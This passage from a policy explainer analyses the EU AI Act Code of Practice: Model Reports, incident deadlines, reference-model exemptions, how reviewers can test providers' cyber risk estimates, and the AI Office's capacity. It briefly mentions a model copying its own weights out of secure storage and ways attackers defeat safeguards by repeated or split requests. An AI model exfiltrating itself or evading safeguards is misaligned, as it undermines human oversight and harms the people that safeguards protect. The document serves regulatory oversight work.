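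The report describes every safeguard and its limitations. For security, it names the kinds of attacker the provider intends to keep out, such as criminal groups or the provider's own staff, and explains how the provider's measures do this. It also outlines how the provider plans to develop the model over the next six months, how future models may differ, and what new safeguards the provider intends to add.

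Finally, the provider attaches any available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, and information on changes that affect systemic risk more widely. These changes might include a training technique that makes capable models much cheaper to build, or signs that people can no longer follow a model's written reasoning. Such information could also help the Office judge other companies' reports. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, the experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter said they expected these documents to give the Office unique insight into providers' risk management.

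### What the Office and the public do not see

Signatories must give the Office an unredacted Model Report, unless national security law requires redactions. For instance, a US developer might have to withhold details of tests that involve classified knowledge of nuclear weapons. Signatories cannot withhold information from the Office because it is a trade secret, and Article 78 of the Act requires the Office to keep commercial information confidential. The Code also requires unredacted access to the Framework, with no exception for national security.

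The provider attaches external evaluators' reports to the file only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail where their size and capacity require it. The provider sends further material only if the Office requests it, including detailed descriptions of the architecture, tests and safeguards, which it must keep for at least ten years after release. It can also wait for a request before compiling the record of its key decisions and the justification for its methods.

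The public receives much less information than the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, a signatory publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A published summary of a Model Report must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. It need not include the probability estimates or the test samples, so outside researchers may be unable to check the reasoning behind the published conclusions.

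### Updates to the Model Report

A provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. The Code's examples include new tools or further training that change what the model can do, a change in how people use it, an incident or near miss involving a similar model, and better testing methods that cast doubt on earlier results.

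If the provider deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before it releases the change. It has a "reasonable" time to complete other updates. A provider that discovers a new weakness in its safeguards therefore has no fixed deadline for updating the report, but it must keep the risk acceptable in the meantime.

A provider must update its reports on its most capable models every six months, even if nothing else has triggered an update. It can skip this update if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, if the provider will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one for every risk the provider has identified.

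### Reports of serious incidents

The time allowed for a first report depends on the harm:

- *Two days* for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- *Five days* for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a model's copying itself out of secure storage.
- *Ten days* for a death.
- *Fifteen days* for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights.

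Deadlines for incident reports are counted in calendar days, unlike those for Frameworks and Model Reports, which are counted in business days. The Code allows for exceptional circumstances. The period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model directly or indirectly caused the harm is enough to require a report. The Code also requires providers to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, news coverage and incident databases. The duty to report covers the model's whole life, so an incident during internal testing before release can require a report.

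The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement, the provider's response, and any recommendations to the authorities. The root cause analysis can follow later. Until the incident is resolved, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks. An incident is resolved once the provider has taken corrective measures to repair the harm where possible and to deal with the related risks.

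Providers do not have to report near misses separately. The Office learns of a near miss if the provider connects it with a later incident or updates its Model Report because of it. This is a weakness for rare, severe risks, where near misses may be the only warning. For example, if a provider catches its model halfway through an attempt to copy its own weights, the Office may learn of it only when it receives the next version of the report.

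On 4 November 2025, the Commission issued a standard form for reporting serious incidents, with fields that follow the Code (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). Under the Code's recitals, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Without this provision, companies might have a strong reason to delay reporting until they had consulted their lawyers.

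### Models "similarly safe" to an earlier one

A provider can do less for a model that is no more dangerous than a *safe reference model*, an earlier model that meets three conditions. First, the earlier model either has been through the full risk assessment, with its Model Report sent to the Office, or was on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025. Second, the provider knows enough about its design and behaviour to make the comparison, so in practice it will usually be one of the provider's own models. Third, there are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

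The new model then counts as similarly safe for a given risk if:

- the provider foresees no materially different risk scenario;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that do not materially increase the risk;
- there is no known difference between the models, for example in behaviour or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

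The provider makes this judgement itself, with a safety margin for what it does not know, and justifies it in the Model Report. If the comparison holds, the provider can skip external evaluation before release, and it does not have to offer external evaluators free access to the model afterwards or publish a summary of the report. It must still send the report itself to the AI Office.

The rule makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. The experts who chaired the drafting wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years. If each one needed full external testing, the few qualified evaluators would spend their time on models that add little risk. The most advanced new models are unlikely to benefit from the rule, because they usually score higher than their predecessors.

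The provision for older models is harder to defend. Until the August 2027 deadline for those models, a provider could justify lighter treatment of a new model by comparing it with one whose risks the provider had never assessed under the Code. The chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the market when the Code appeared. All three could serve as reference models, although the Office had received no Model Report on any of them.

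Small increases could also add up. If a provider compares each new model with the one before, and each scores 3% higher, the tenth successor scores about 34% higher than the original. The Code doesn't clearly prevent this. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, but it is unclear whether a model that skipped external evaluation under this rule meets that requirement. The Office could close the gap by insisting that providers always compare new models with the last one that external evaluators tested.

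If a reference model turns out not to be safe, the provider has six months to find another or to carry out the steps it skipped. During that time, the provider must still keep the newer model's risks acceptable.

### When no external evaluator tests the model

For other models, independent external evaluators must test for each systemic risk before release. They need expertise in that risk and in testing models, adequate information security, and an agreement to protect confidential information if they need access to it. Their finances, operations and management must be independent of the provider. The provider must give them enough time, information and access, including, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible.

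A provider that finds no qualified evaluator may go ahead without an external test, but only if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. The Model Report must explain how the provider met these conditions.

Some exemption is necessary because few people can test whether a model would help to build a biological weapon, and a provider should not have to choose between an unqualified tester and no release. But the exemption depends on whether the provider *failed to appoint* an evaluator, and its wording does not mention the terms the provider offered. Qualified people might turn down a contract because it pays badly or gives them a week for work that needs a month. The Code's recitals call for an interpretation that serves the aim of reducing systemic risk, so the Office could reject the exemption if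 the provider's terms caused the refusals. To check this, the Office would need to see the call for evaluators, the offers and the refusals. The Code does not expressly require the provider to include any of these in the report.

After release, the provider must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one. This duty applies even if the provider shows that it found no independent evaluators before release. The provider normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators can give the Office evidence that does not depend on the provider's account, although the model is already in use by then.

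### Providers outside the Code

A provider that has not signed the Safety and Security chapter, such as Meta, must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance under Article 55(2) of the Act, but does not have to produce a Framework or a Model Report in the Code's format. xAI signed this chapter, so it must send the same reports as Google or OpenAI.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must report the measures it has taken and explain how they meet its obligations, for instance through a *gap analysis*, which compares its own measures with those in the Code. Suppose a company tests its models for cyber risks but never estimates the probability of an attack. Measure 3.4 of the Code requires such an estimate, so a gap analysis would show the difference, and the company would have to explain why its approach is good enough.

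The Code's deadlines do not bind providers that have not signed it. The Act still requires them to notify the Commission of a model within two weeks and to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The FAQ sets no date for them to explain their measures. They can expect more requests for information and for access to their models than signatories, since the Office will know less about how they work. A signatory can withdraw from the Code at any time and would then be in the same position.

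### No approval before release

Neither Article 55 nor the Code requires a provider to wait for the AI Office's consent before releasing a model. In the example above, the Office has the Framework for more than three months before release, but it may receive the Model Report only on the day customers get the model.

A signatory may delay the full report by up to 15 business days if the Office considers that the signatory is acting in good faith. In the meantime, it must supply an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any changes in the wider risk landscape. The interim report need not include the results of the risk modelling, the test results or the description of the safeguards. During the first three weeks after release, the Office could therefore have the provider's reasons without most of the evidence for them.

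The Code presents the delay as a way to make releases easier. Providers may also keep training and adjusting a model until shortly before release, so a report written months in advance would describe an unfinished model. If the Office had to approve models, it would need to decide quickly on every new one and would be partly responsible for any harm from a model it had cleared.

The Office has some information about a model before its release. It learns from the notification that the model is coming, and the previous model's report should contain a six-month outlook. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*, the Commission expects providers to collaborate informally with the Office's technical staff. A provider that wants to avoid trouble later may well share its test results early. The Code does not require this, however, and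 the provider with the weakest case has the least reason to do so.

The timing matters more when the provider cannot withdraw the model after release. In the invented cyber example, the model adds €28 million in expected losses a year, or about €1.6 million in three weeks if the losses accrue evenly. If the model runs on the provider's own servers, the provider can restrict or withdraw it once the Office finds a mistake, preventing most of the later losses. If the provider has published the weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies, and the model may go on causing harm for years even if the Office finds the mistake three weeks after release. The Code's examples of safeguards include withholding the weights at first, but the provider chooses which safeguards to use.

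## How to check the risk model in a Model Report

The AI Office has to judge from a Model Report whether it can rely on the provider's estimate of each risk. The Code of Practice specifies in detail what the provider must write, but contains no procedure or scoring scheme for reviewing the report.

### What the AI Office has told signatories

Some of the Office's thinking is visible in the Signatory Taskforce. According to the European Commission, the signatories set it up to help everyone apply the Code coherently.

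Part of its July 2026 meeting covered the Safety and Security chapter. *Dispatch from Brussels* (Maiziere, 2026), a newsletter from the British trade association techUK, reports that the Office explained how providers can analyse the use of their models as part of monitoring after release. The Office considers evidence of actual use relevant to several stages of the risk assessment, and says it complements testing before release but cannot replace it.

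This evidence can only partly test a risk model's assumptions. In the invented cyber example, usage records cannot confirm that 10% of criminal groups attempt an attack each year, because the provider doesn't see groups that use a competitor's model or no model. But a sharp rise in attempts to misuse the provider's model would be a reason to doubt the 10% figure.

Maiziere adds to CADE's account that the Office wants evidentiary as well as procedural safeguards for marginal-risk clauses, which refer to competitors' unsafe models. Presumably, a provider would have to show that the competitor's model is as dangerous as the provider claims. Both accounts cover only how to interpret the Code. Neither contains a finding on any provider's Model Report or a standard the Office would use to judge one.

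GovAI, a research organisation, has proposed a standard for one small part of the report, the model specification (the principles a model should follow). Its policy brief, *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, turns the Code's few lines on specifications into a rubric. One criterion is that the provider includes the system prompts for all its products that use the model, such as its website and mobile app. The brief suggests that the rubric could help the Office interpret the Code. This approach works for a specification because a reader can see whether each item is there, but a risk model can contain every required item and still reach the wrong conclusion.

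### Seven questions for a reviewer

Each question below follows from the text of the Code, so a reviewer who finds a fault can cite the relevant provision. The questions are not the Office's own procedure. The Future of Life Institute reproduces the Code online.

| Question | Basis in the Code |
|---|---|
| Are important scenarios missing? | Measure 2.2 and Appendix 1, on scenarios and sources of risk |
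| Does each test measure a step in the pathway? | Measure 3.3 and Appendix 3.1, on risk modelling and valid tests |
| Where do the numbers come from? | Measure 7.3, on reporting results, assumptions and uncertainties |
| Does the conclusion survive other plausible assumptions? | Measure 4.1, on the safety margin |
| Do the risk tiers follow from the harm? | Measure 4.1, on justifying the tiers |
| Do the tests support the credit given to safeguards? | Appendix 3.3, on testing safeguards |
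| Would the evidence change the decision? | Measures 4.2 and 7.2, on reasons for proceeding |

### Missing scenarios

A missing scenario doesn't show up as an error in the text, so a reviewer has to find it by comparing different parts of the report. For example, the provider might write that customers run the model as an agent with control of their computers, while every scenario involves a person typing questions into a chat window. The scenarios would then leave out a use that the provider has described.

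Reviewers can make a similar comparison with the section on security. The Code requires a provider's security goal to cover outside attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A provider that expects such people to try to steal its model should also expect them to try to use it, so if its cyber scenarios involve only amateurs, it should explain why.

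The invented example has one scenario, in which 200 criminal groups attack large companies. It omits state attackers, attacks on hospitals or power grids, and attacks that the AI model starts by itself while doing legitimate work. It also assumes 200 groups both with and without the AI model. The Code's description of cyber offence includes "lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", but a fixed number of groups excludes that effect.

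Suppose the model also allows 100 new groups of amateurs to make one attempt each, and the report leaves them out. If 3% succeed and each success costs €2 million, they add three successes to the reported 2.4, but only €6 million to the reported €48 million. How serious the omission is depends on whether the provider's limit is on the number of attacks or the money lost.

The Code doesn't require a provider to cover every possible scenario, which would be impossible. A provider can leave one out if it explains why that scenario would add little. The fault to look for is an obvious scenario that the provider never mentions, particularly if its list covers only the kinds of attack for which statistics exist.

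### Tests that match no step

A reviewer can list the steps of the pathway and write the test that measures each step next to it. In the example, a group decides to attack, gets past the model's safeguards, breaks into a company's network, spreads through it and does €20 million of damage. The provider's uplift study covers breaking in and perhaps spreading. The other steps have no test, so the provider needs another source for each.

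The opposite fault is a test that isn't tied to any step in the risk model. The report typically gives a long table of benchmark scores and then a conclusion about risk, with nothing to connect the two. This is common in what companies publish. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), many companies' safety frameworks do not explicitly link capabilities to their potential real-world impact.

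A test can measure the right step under the wrong conditions. The Code suggests that providers document how the test environment differs from the real one. The reviewer needs these details because a bare statement that the test was "realistic" can't be assessed. For each difference, the reviewer should check which way it biases the result. For example, a practice network with no security staff makes attacks look easier than they are, while a limit of one afternoon per task makes them look harder, because a real group could spend weeks.

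### The source of each number

The provider should label each figure in a risk model to show whether it comes from a measurement, past records, expert judgement or an assumption. A missing label is the easiest fault to spot. A reviewer should also be suspicious of a result that is more precise than its inputs. For example, a loss of €48.3 million is too precise if the estimated number of criminal groups used to calculate it could be wrong by half.

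Where the risk model relies on expert judgement, the reviewer needs to know who the experts were, how many took part and how far they disagreed. An average of five estimates from the provider's own staff is weak evidence about criminals. The provider should also disclose whether it used a language model in place of experts, given how far the model's estimates diverged from the experts' in SaferAI's study of cyberattacks.

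Measurements have errors too. Suppose the uplift study had 20 testers in each group, with one task each. Five succeeded without the model and 12 with it, which gives the 25% and 60% in the example and a ratio of 2.4. The usual 95% confidence interval for that ratio, a range that allows for chance in so small a sample, comes from the formula

2.4 × exp(±1.96 × √(1/12 − 1/20 + 1/5 − 1/20)).

The result is a range from about 1.04 to 5.6. If the provider applies this range to the 5% success rate of real attacks, expected losses are between €21 million and €111 million a year. With ten times as many testers and the same percentages, expected losses would be between €37 million and €63 million. The reviewer can do this calculation only if the provider reports the number of testers as well as the percentages.

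A larger study would narrow the confidence interval but would not show whether the ratio also holds for attacks on real companies, so the whole estimate can look more certain than it is.

### Other plausible assumptions

In a sensitivity test, the reviewer changes an input to another defensible value and recalculates the result. The most obvious input to change in the example is the share of groups that attempt an attack. The provider kept it at 10%, but more criminal groups may well try once their chances of success have more than doubled.

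If the model also doubles this share to 20%, there are 40 attempts a year. At a 12% success rate, the expected number of successes is 4.8 and the expected losses are €96 million, twice the reported figure. The losses the model adds more than double, from €28 million to €76 million, because losses without the model stay at €20 million.

| Assumption changed | Expected successes per year | Expected losses per year |
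|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | €48 million |
| 20% of groups try | 4.8 | €96 million |
| Success rate rises only to 8.5%, half the assumed gain | 1.7 | €34 million |
| 20% of groups try, and success rate rises only to 8.5% | 3.4 | €68 million |
| Each success costs €40 million | 2.4 | €96 million |
| 20% of groups try, and each success costs €40 million | 4.8 | €192 million |

Whether these differences matter depends on the provider's limit. Suppose the limit is €100 million a year, and the provider's safety margin requires the estimate to stay at or below half of that. The reported €48 million meets this requirement. An estimate of €96 million is still under the limit, but changing one assumption has used up nearly the whole margin, which also has to cover circumvented safeguards and later improvements in the AI model.

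The reviewer can also calculate how much an input must change to alter the decision. Here, an increase from 20 attempts a year to 21 raises expected losses to €50.4 million, above the €50 million allowed. No police statistics are accurate enough to distinguish 20 attempts from 21, so the provider cannot tell whether expected losses are within the limit.

This weakness may appear in a Model Report as a single estimate with no range. A provider can also report ranges but vary only the inputs that hardly affect the result, or vary each input separately when they are likely to change together. For example, an AI model that makes attacks easier could both attract more groups and help them attack richer targets.

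A reviewer can also vary how the provider combines its test results. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) grouped 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four named risks and scored 18 models. The researchers altered the test requests without removing the harm and also tested the models in simulated deployment settings. Using the worst results instead of the average lowered the models' scores by 14 to 37 points.

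The worst result is usually the better guide to deliberate misuse, because attackers can choose whichever method works. An average might hide one method that almost always succeeds among nine that almost always fail. The average may be more informative for harm from ordinary use. Emmerson and colleagues' scores summarise benchmark results and do not estimate the probability of a harm, so they can show that a conclusion is fragile but not how large the risk is.

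### Tiers that follow the model's scores

A provider must define a risk tier that its model has not reached. It could meet this requirement by setting a tier just above the model's latest score, regardless of the harm the model could do at that level. The reviewer can test the provider's justification for its tiers by starting from the harm.

In the example, the €50 million that the provider allows corresponds to a success rate of 12.5% for 20 attempts, which is 2.5 times the rate without the model. Testers without the model completed 25% of the tasks, so the tier should begin where testers with the model complete 62.5%. Testers with the model completed 60%, just below that threshold.

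But if 20% of groups try, the same €50 million allows a success rate of only 6.25%. The tier then begins at a test score of about 31%, and the model scores far above that. The test score at which the tier should begin therefore depends on how criminals behave.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies from a research organisation that tests AI models. Its sample cyber tier starts from a harm, covering a model that can carry out damaging cyberattacks without human help, at no more than the cost of hiring human experts. The test for this is whether the model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The stated concern is that destructive attacks would become more frequent and overwhelm existing defences.

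A reviewer can see how this tier relates to the harm, but the template does not explain why the line is at eight hours. METR cautions that its sample safeguards may not be sufficient and says it does not consider the template state of the art.

Vague wording in a tier's definition is another sign of trouble. If a tier begins at "meaningful uplift" and the provider doesn't define "meaningful", nobody can tell whether a model has reached it. The reviewer should also compare the tiers with earlier versions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version of August 2025. Its Grok 4 model had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. xAI may have removed them for another reason, but a regulator should ask why. When a signatory changes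 its tiers, the Office can compare the reason given in the changelog with the new model's results.

The provider's forecasts should also be consistent with the rest of its case. If the provider expects to reach the next tier in four months, but the safety margin in its Model Report allows for no improvement before the next six-monthly update, either the forecast or the margin is wrong.

### Too much credit for safeguards

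The Model Report contains two risk estimates, one with the safeguards in place and one with the model's full abilities drawn out. The difference between them is how much the provider thinks its safeguards reduce the risk.

The 12% success rate in the example assumes that attackers have full use of the model. Suppose the provider finds in a test that its safeguards block 80% of harmful requests, and concludes that only 20% of attackers get any help. The average success rate is then 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 5%, or 6.4%. Expected losses fall from €48 million to about €26 million a year, of which the model adds only €6 million.

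But the test measured single requests, and an attacker can try again. If each request has an independent 20% chance of getting through, 89% of attackers will get at least one of ten requests through (1 − 0.8^10). The success rate of attacks then rises to about 11.2% and expected losses rise to €45 million, so the safeguards prevent only €3 million of losses.

Real attempts are not independent. The safeguards would be better than this calculation suggests if the provider suspended an account after the third suspicious request, and worse if an attacker published a method that works every time. Either way, the refusal rate for single requests does not justify the claim about attackers. The provider would need a test in which skilled people keep trying for as long as a criminal group would.

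A reviewer can cite Appendix 3.3 of the Code to demand such a test. The more the provider's decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the provider must test it, including against people who try to defeat it. The provider must also consider whether the safeguard is likely to become less effective.

A provider can also make an error when estimating the combined effect of several safeguards. If three safeguards each stop 80% of attacks, a provider might multiply the three failure rates and claim that only 0.8% get through (0.2^3). The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. A criminal who splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts may get past all three.

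The reviewer should also check that the provider tested the safeguards on the version it plans to release. A filter on the provider's servers doesn't restrict people who download the model's weights and run them elsewhere.

### Evidence that could not change the decision

A reviewer can start by setting the test results aside and asking which results would have led the provider to hold the model back. In the example, a score of 62.5% or more on the intrusion tasks should have done so. If the provider would have released the model even at 80%, arguing that criminal groups have too few staff to use it, the test did not influence the decision, and the reviewer should examine the claim about staff.

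The conditions under which the provider says its justification would fail need the same scrutiny, because a condition that nobody can observe will never lead to a new assessment. "If the risk becomes unacceptable" meets the Code's requirement in form only. A rise in the share of groups that attempt an attack is a better condition, if somebody can count the attempts.

The reviewer also needs to know what baseline the provider is comparing its model with. Suppose a competitor's model already raises attackers' success rate to 12%. If the baseline includes that model, the provider's own model adds nothing to expected losses, which remain at €48 million. If the competitor reasons the same way, neither company takes responsibility for the €28 million increase over the original level.

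This is a numerical example of a marginal-risk clause. Stelling and colleagues found such clauses in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which they assessed, the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer had equally dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection.

The reasoning behind these clauses has some merit, because withholding a model that adds no risk would deprive people of its benefits without making anyone safer. But the provider must show that attackers could use the other model just as well, and that it will stay available. If the competitor withdrew its model or improved its safeguards, the provider's model would account for the whole increase in risk.

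### What researchers found in published frameworks

Model Reports are confidential, so outside researchers have to work from what companies publish. Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, assessed the safety frameworks that 12 companies published after the 2024 international AI summit in Seoul. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two other researchers reviewed all the scores.

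The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found in any framework on every criterion would have scored 54%. On risk modelling, Meta scored 41% and xAI 31%, and the others scored between 4% and 29%. Several results bear directly on the questions above:

| Subject | Result for the 12 frameworks |
|---|---|
| New kinds of risk | All scored 10% or less on processes for finding them |
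| Probability and severity | None gave scores for its risk models |
| Changes outside the model, such as attackers' abilities | Ten scored 10% or less on monitoring them |
| Numerical capability thresholds | Eight scored 10% or less |
| Numerical targets for safeguards against misuse | None scored above 10% |
| Showing that thresholds and safeguards together keep risk acceptable | None scored above 50% |
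| Halting development if safeguards fall short | The best four scored 50% |

These figures do not measure compliance with the Code. Stelling and colleagues used a different benchmark, although they note that some of its criteria resemble the Code's provisions. They scored only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The benchmark came largely from SaferAI, which develops quantitative risk models and helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write the framework that came third.

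The ranking also depends on the method. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave them 5% and 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, whereas other assessments also count safety research and reports on individual models.

The more specific findings are more reliable than the totals. Anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability, and the absence of numerical limits is consistent with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which says that companies' safety frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. The report also notes that outsiders have rarely assessed whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because little information is public and no standardised external audits exist.

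The confidential documents may be considerably better than the public frameworks, since Model Reports must include the estimates of probability and severity that were missing from the frameworks' risk models. A company can also do less than it commits to in its framework. xAI had committed to share its test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, a public document on a model's tests and limits. Some frameworks have changed since the study. Anthropic, for example, replaced its policy in February 2026.

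### A published scenario from Meta

Meta's framework contains one of the most concrete published scenarios, which Stelling and colleagues reproduce. The harm is a fully automated attack on a large company's network that has up-to-date software and requires a second form of identification at login. The model gets in, finds sensitive data, gains more privileges, spreads through the network and removes the data. The attack is quick or costs much less than it would on the black market. The capability Meta associates with this scenario is solving complex "capture-the-flag" challenges, a type of hacking competition, as reliably as a professional.

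The scenario does well on two of the questions because Meta derives the capability from a harm and names testable steps. But Meta's proposed test covers only part of the pathway. Solving a competition puzzle is some evidence that a model can break into a system, but weaker evidence that it could go unnoticed while a company's security team is looking for it.

The scenario doesn't include the number of attackers, how often they try, their probability of success or the cost per attack. Meta also doesn't specify how much cheaper than the black market the attack must be. It commits to reducing risk to "moderate levels", without defining "moderate", and to stopping development of models that would "uniquely enable" a scenario. A reader can judge whether the attack is plausible, but not how often Meta expects it to happen.

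xAI's framework has a similar gap. It describes five steps by which someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, the only full risk model that Stelling and colleagues found in any of the frameworks. For misuse, xAI sets a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. This defines how severe an event would have to be but not what probability of it xAI would accept.

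xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter, so it must estimate the probability in its Model Report, even if only in words. The AI Office would have to ask Meta, which did not sign, for the missing figures.

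## The AI Office's staff, outside experts and contractors

Checking a risk model takes knowledge of cyberattacks, biology, AI testing and statistics, and few people know all four subjects. The AI Office employs some specialists and relies on a scientific panel, paid contractors and other EU bodies for the rest.

### Staff

In June 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, told the European Parliament that the Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. She was answering Piotr Müller, a Polish member, who had asked after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly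 in cybersecurity. Soares's figures for July are 145 and 38, and a few departures could explain the difference.

The 40 are a better guide to the Office's capacity for review than the 140, because several of the Office's six units, such as the one for robotics, have little to do with Model Reports. Review also requires people who can turn technical findings into legal decisions, and according to the European Commission, the Office employs lawyers and economists and has a unit for regulation and compliance.

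The Office took two years to reach its planned size. Eunews (2024) reported in May 2024 that it would have 140 staff. Around the end of that year, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, counted about 85, only about 30 of whom worked on implementing the AI Act. The total passed 100 by mid-2025, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*.

The Office's duties have grown too. Since August 2026 it has enforced the Act's transparency rules and bans for some AI systems, including those built into the largest online platforms. It runs separate channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other providers' models, as 1848 describes. A whistleblower could point reviewers to the weakest part of a Model Report, but someone has to read and follow up the message.

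Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article from autumn 2025, explains why recruitment was slow. The Office then had more than 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year. Its job postings offered the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn over $1 million. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The Commission employs only EU citizens and faces pressure to balance nationalities.

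Even so, the safety unit attracted people with relevant experience, including Jan Brauner from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. At least two members of the Office left to join the UK institute in 2025. In a unit of 40, losing one specialist can leave nobody to review a particular risk.

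### The Lead Scientific Adviser

In July 2026 the Commission named Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, as the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. He supports its scientific work on general-purpose models, including testing, evaluation, innovation and adoption. According to 1848, he researches the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems. Verification in computer science means proving that a system behaves as specified. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model as a whole, but a specialist in verification should quickly notice when a provider claims more than its evidence supports.

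Applications closed in December 2024, and the Office filled the post about 19 months later. The Office therefore had no Lead Scientific Adviser while the experts were writing the Code, or for almost all of the first year that Article 55 applied.

### The Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel gives the Office access to people it could not employ. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, two months before the enforcement powers began. Members serve 24-month terms, which the Commission can renew. Most work in universities, and others work in public bodies, independent research or civil society. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës of Belgium.

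At least four-fifths of the Panel's members must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of these countries. On the list published by the European Commission, 11 of the 60 members come from elsewhere, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada, a pioneer of modern AI. The members' fields include risk assessment methods, capability testing, cyber offence, providers' security and measuring computing power. The Panel has at least one specialist in risk modelling, Anna Katariina Wisakanto, lead author of the method that places likelihood and severity in broad bands.

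The list, last updated in November 2026, also includes an Alessandro Abate of Italy, presumably the Lead Scientific Adviser. The Panel's independence rules concern AI providers, so they do not forbid a member from also advising the Office. But the Panel can formally warn the Office of a risk it has overlooked, and someone with both roles could be involved in both issuing and receiving that warning.

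The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members of the scientific panel from working for a provider, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, at any point during their term. Members must declare any interest, their own or a close family member's, that might reasonably appear to compromise their judgement, and the Commission publishes these declarations. They also sign a declaration of confidentiality. The Commission can dismiss a member who breaks these rules.

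These restrictions apply only during the term, so an expert could leave an AI company shortly before joining the Panel or join one shortly afterwards. They also do not expressly exclude people who work for the Office's own contractors, who might have to give an opinion on a test their employer designed. The declaration of interest should reveal this, and the Panel's secretariat, which has to manage conflicts of interest, could recommend somebody else for the task.

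For each task, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur to lead the work and two contributors, after consulting the chair. It pays them if the Office requested the work. The Panel can also start work itself, including on a formal alert, but the regulation then provides only for expenses. Members with full-time jobs therefore have less reason to look for problems the Office has not asked about.

Members are not automatically entitled to read providers' confidential documents. If a rapporteur needs information from a provider, at least a third of the members, or 20 people, must first authorise a request to the Office. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request covers only what is necessary. The Office decides within two weeks of receiving a complete request. If it agrees and the Commission obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and the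 two contributors can read them, for a limited time.

This protects trade secrets and reduces the risk of leaks, but it means most of the Panel's 60 experts will never see the evidence in a given case, so the Panel is a poor substitute for staff. It is better suited to questions that do not depend on one company's documents, such as whether a method of estimating risk still counts as state of the art under the Code.

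On 9 October 2026 the Panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of models. It also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and whether people can still monitor what models are doing. The Commission must normally publish the Panel's opinions, unless doing so would reveal confidential business information or harm the EU's strategic interests.

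### Contractors

The Office also pays outside organisations for technical assistance. The contracts are worth €9.08 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, and come in six lots. A post on the online forum LessWrong, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, lists €2 million for cyber offence, €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, €1.8 million for loss of control and €1.2 million for harmful manipulation. That leaves €2.28 million for the other two lots, which cover sociotechnical risks and the testing of AI agents.

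The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice describes what the contractors for the five risks deliver, with some variation between lots:

- risk models, risk scenarios and thresholds, developed in workshops with the Office;
- new tests that only the Commission can see, and existing public tests fitted to the risk models;
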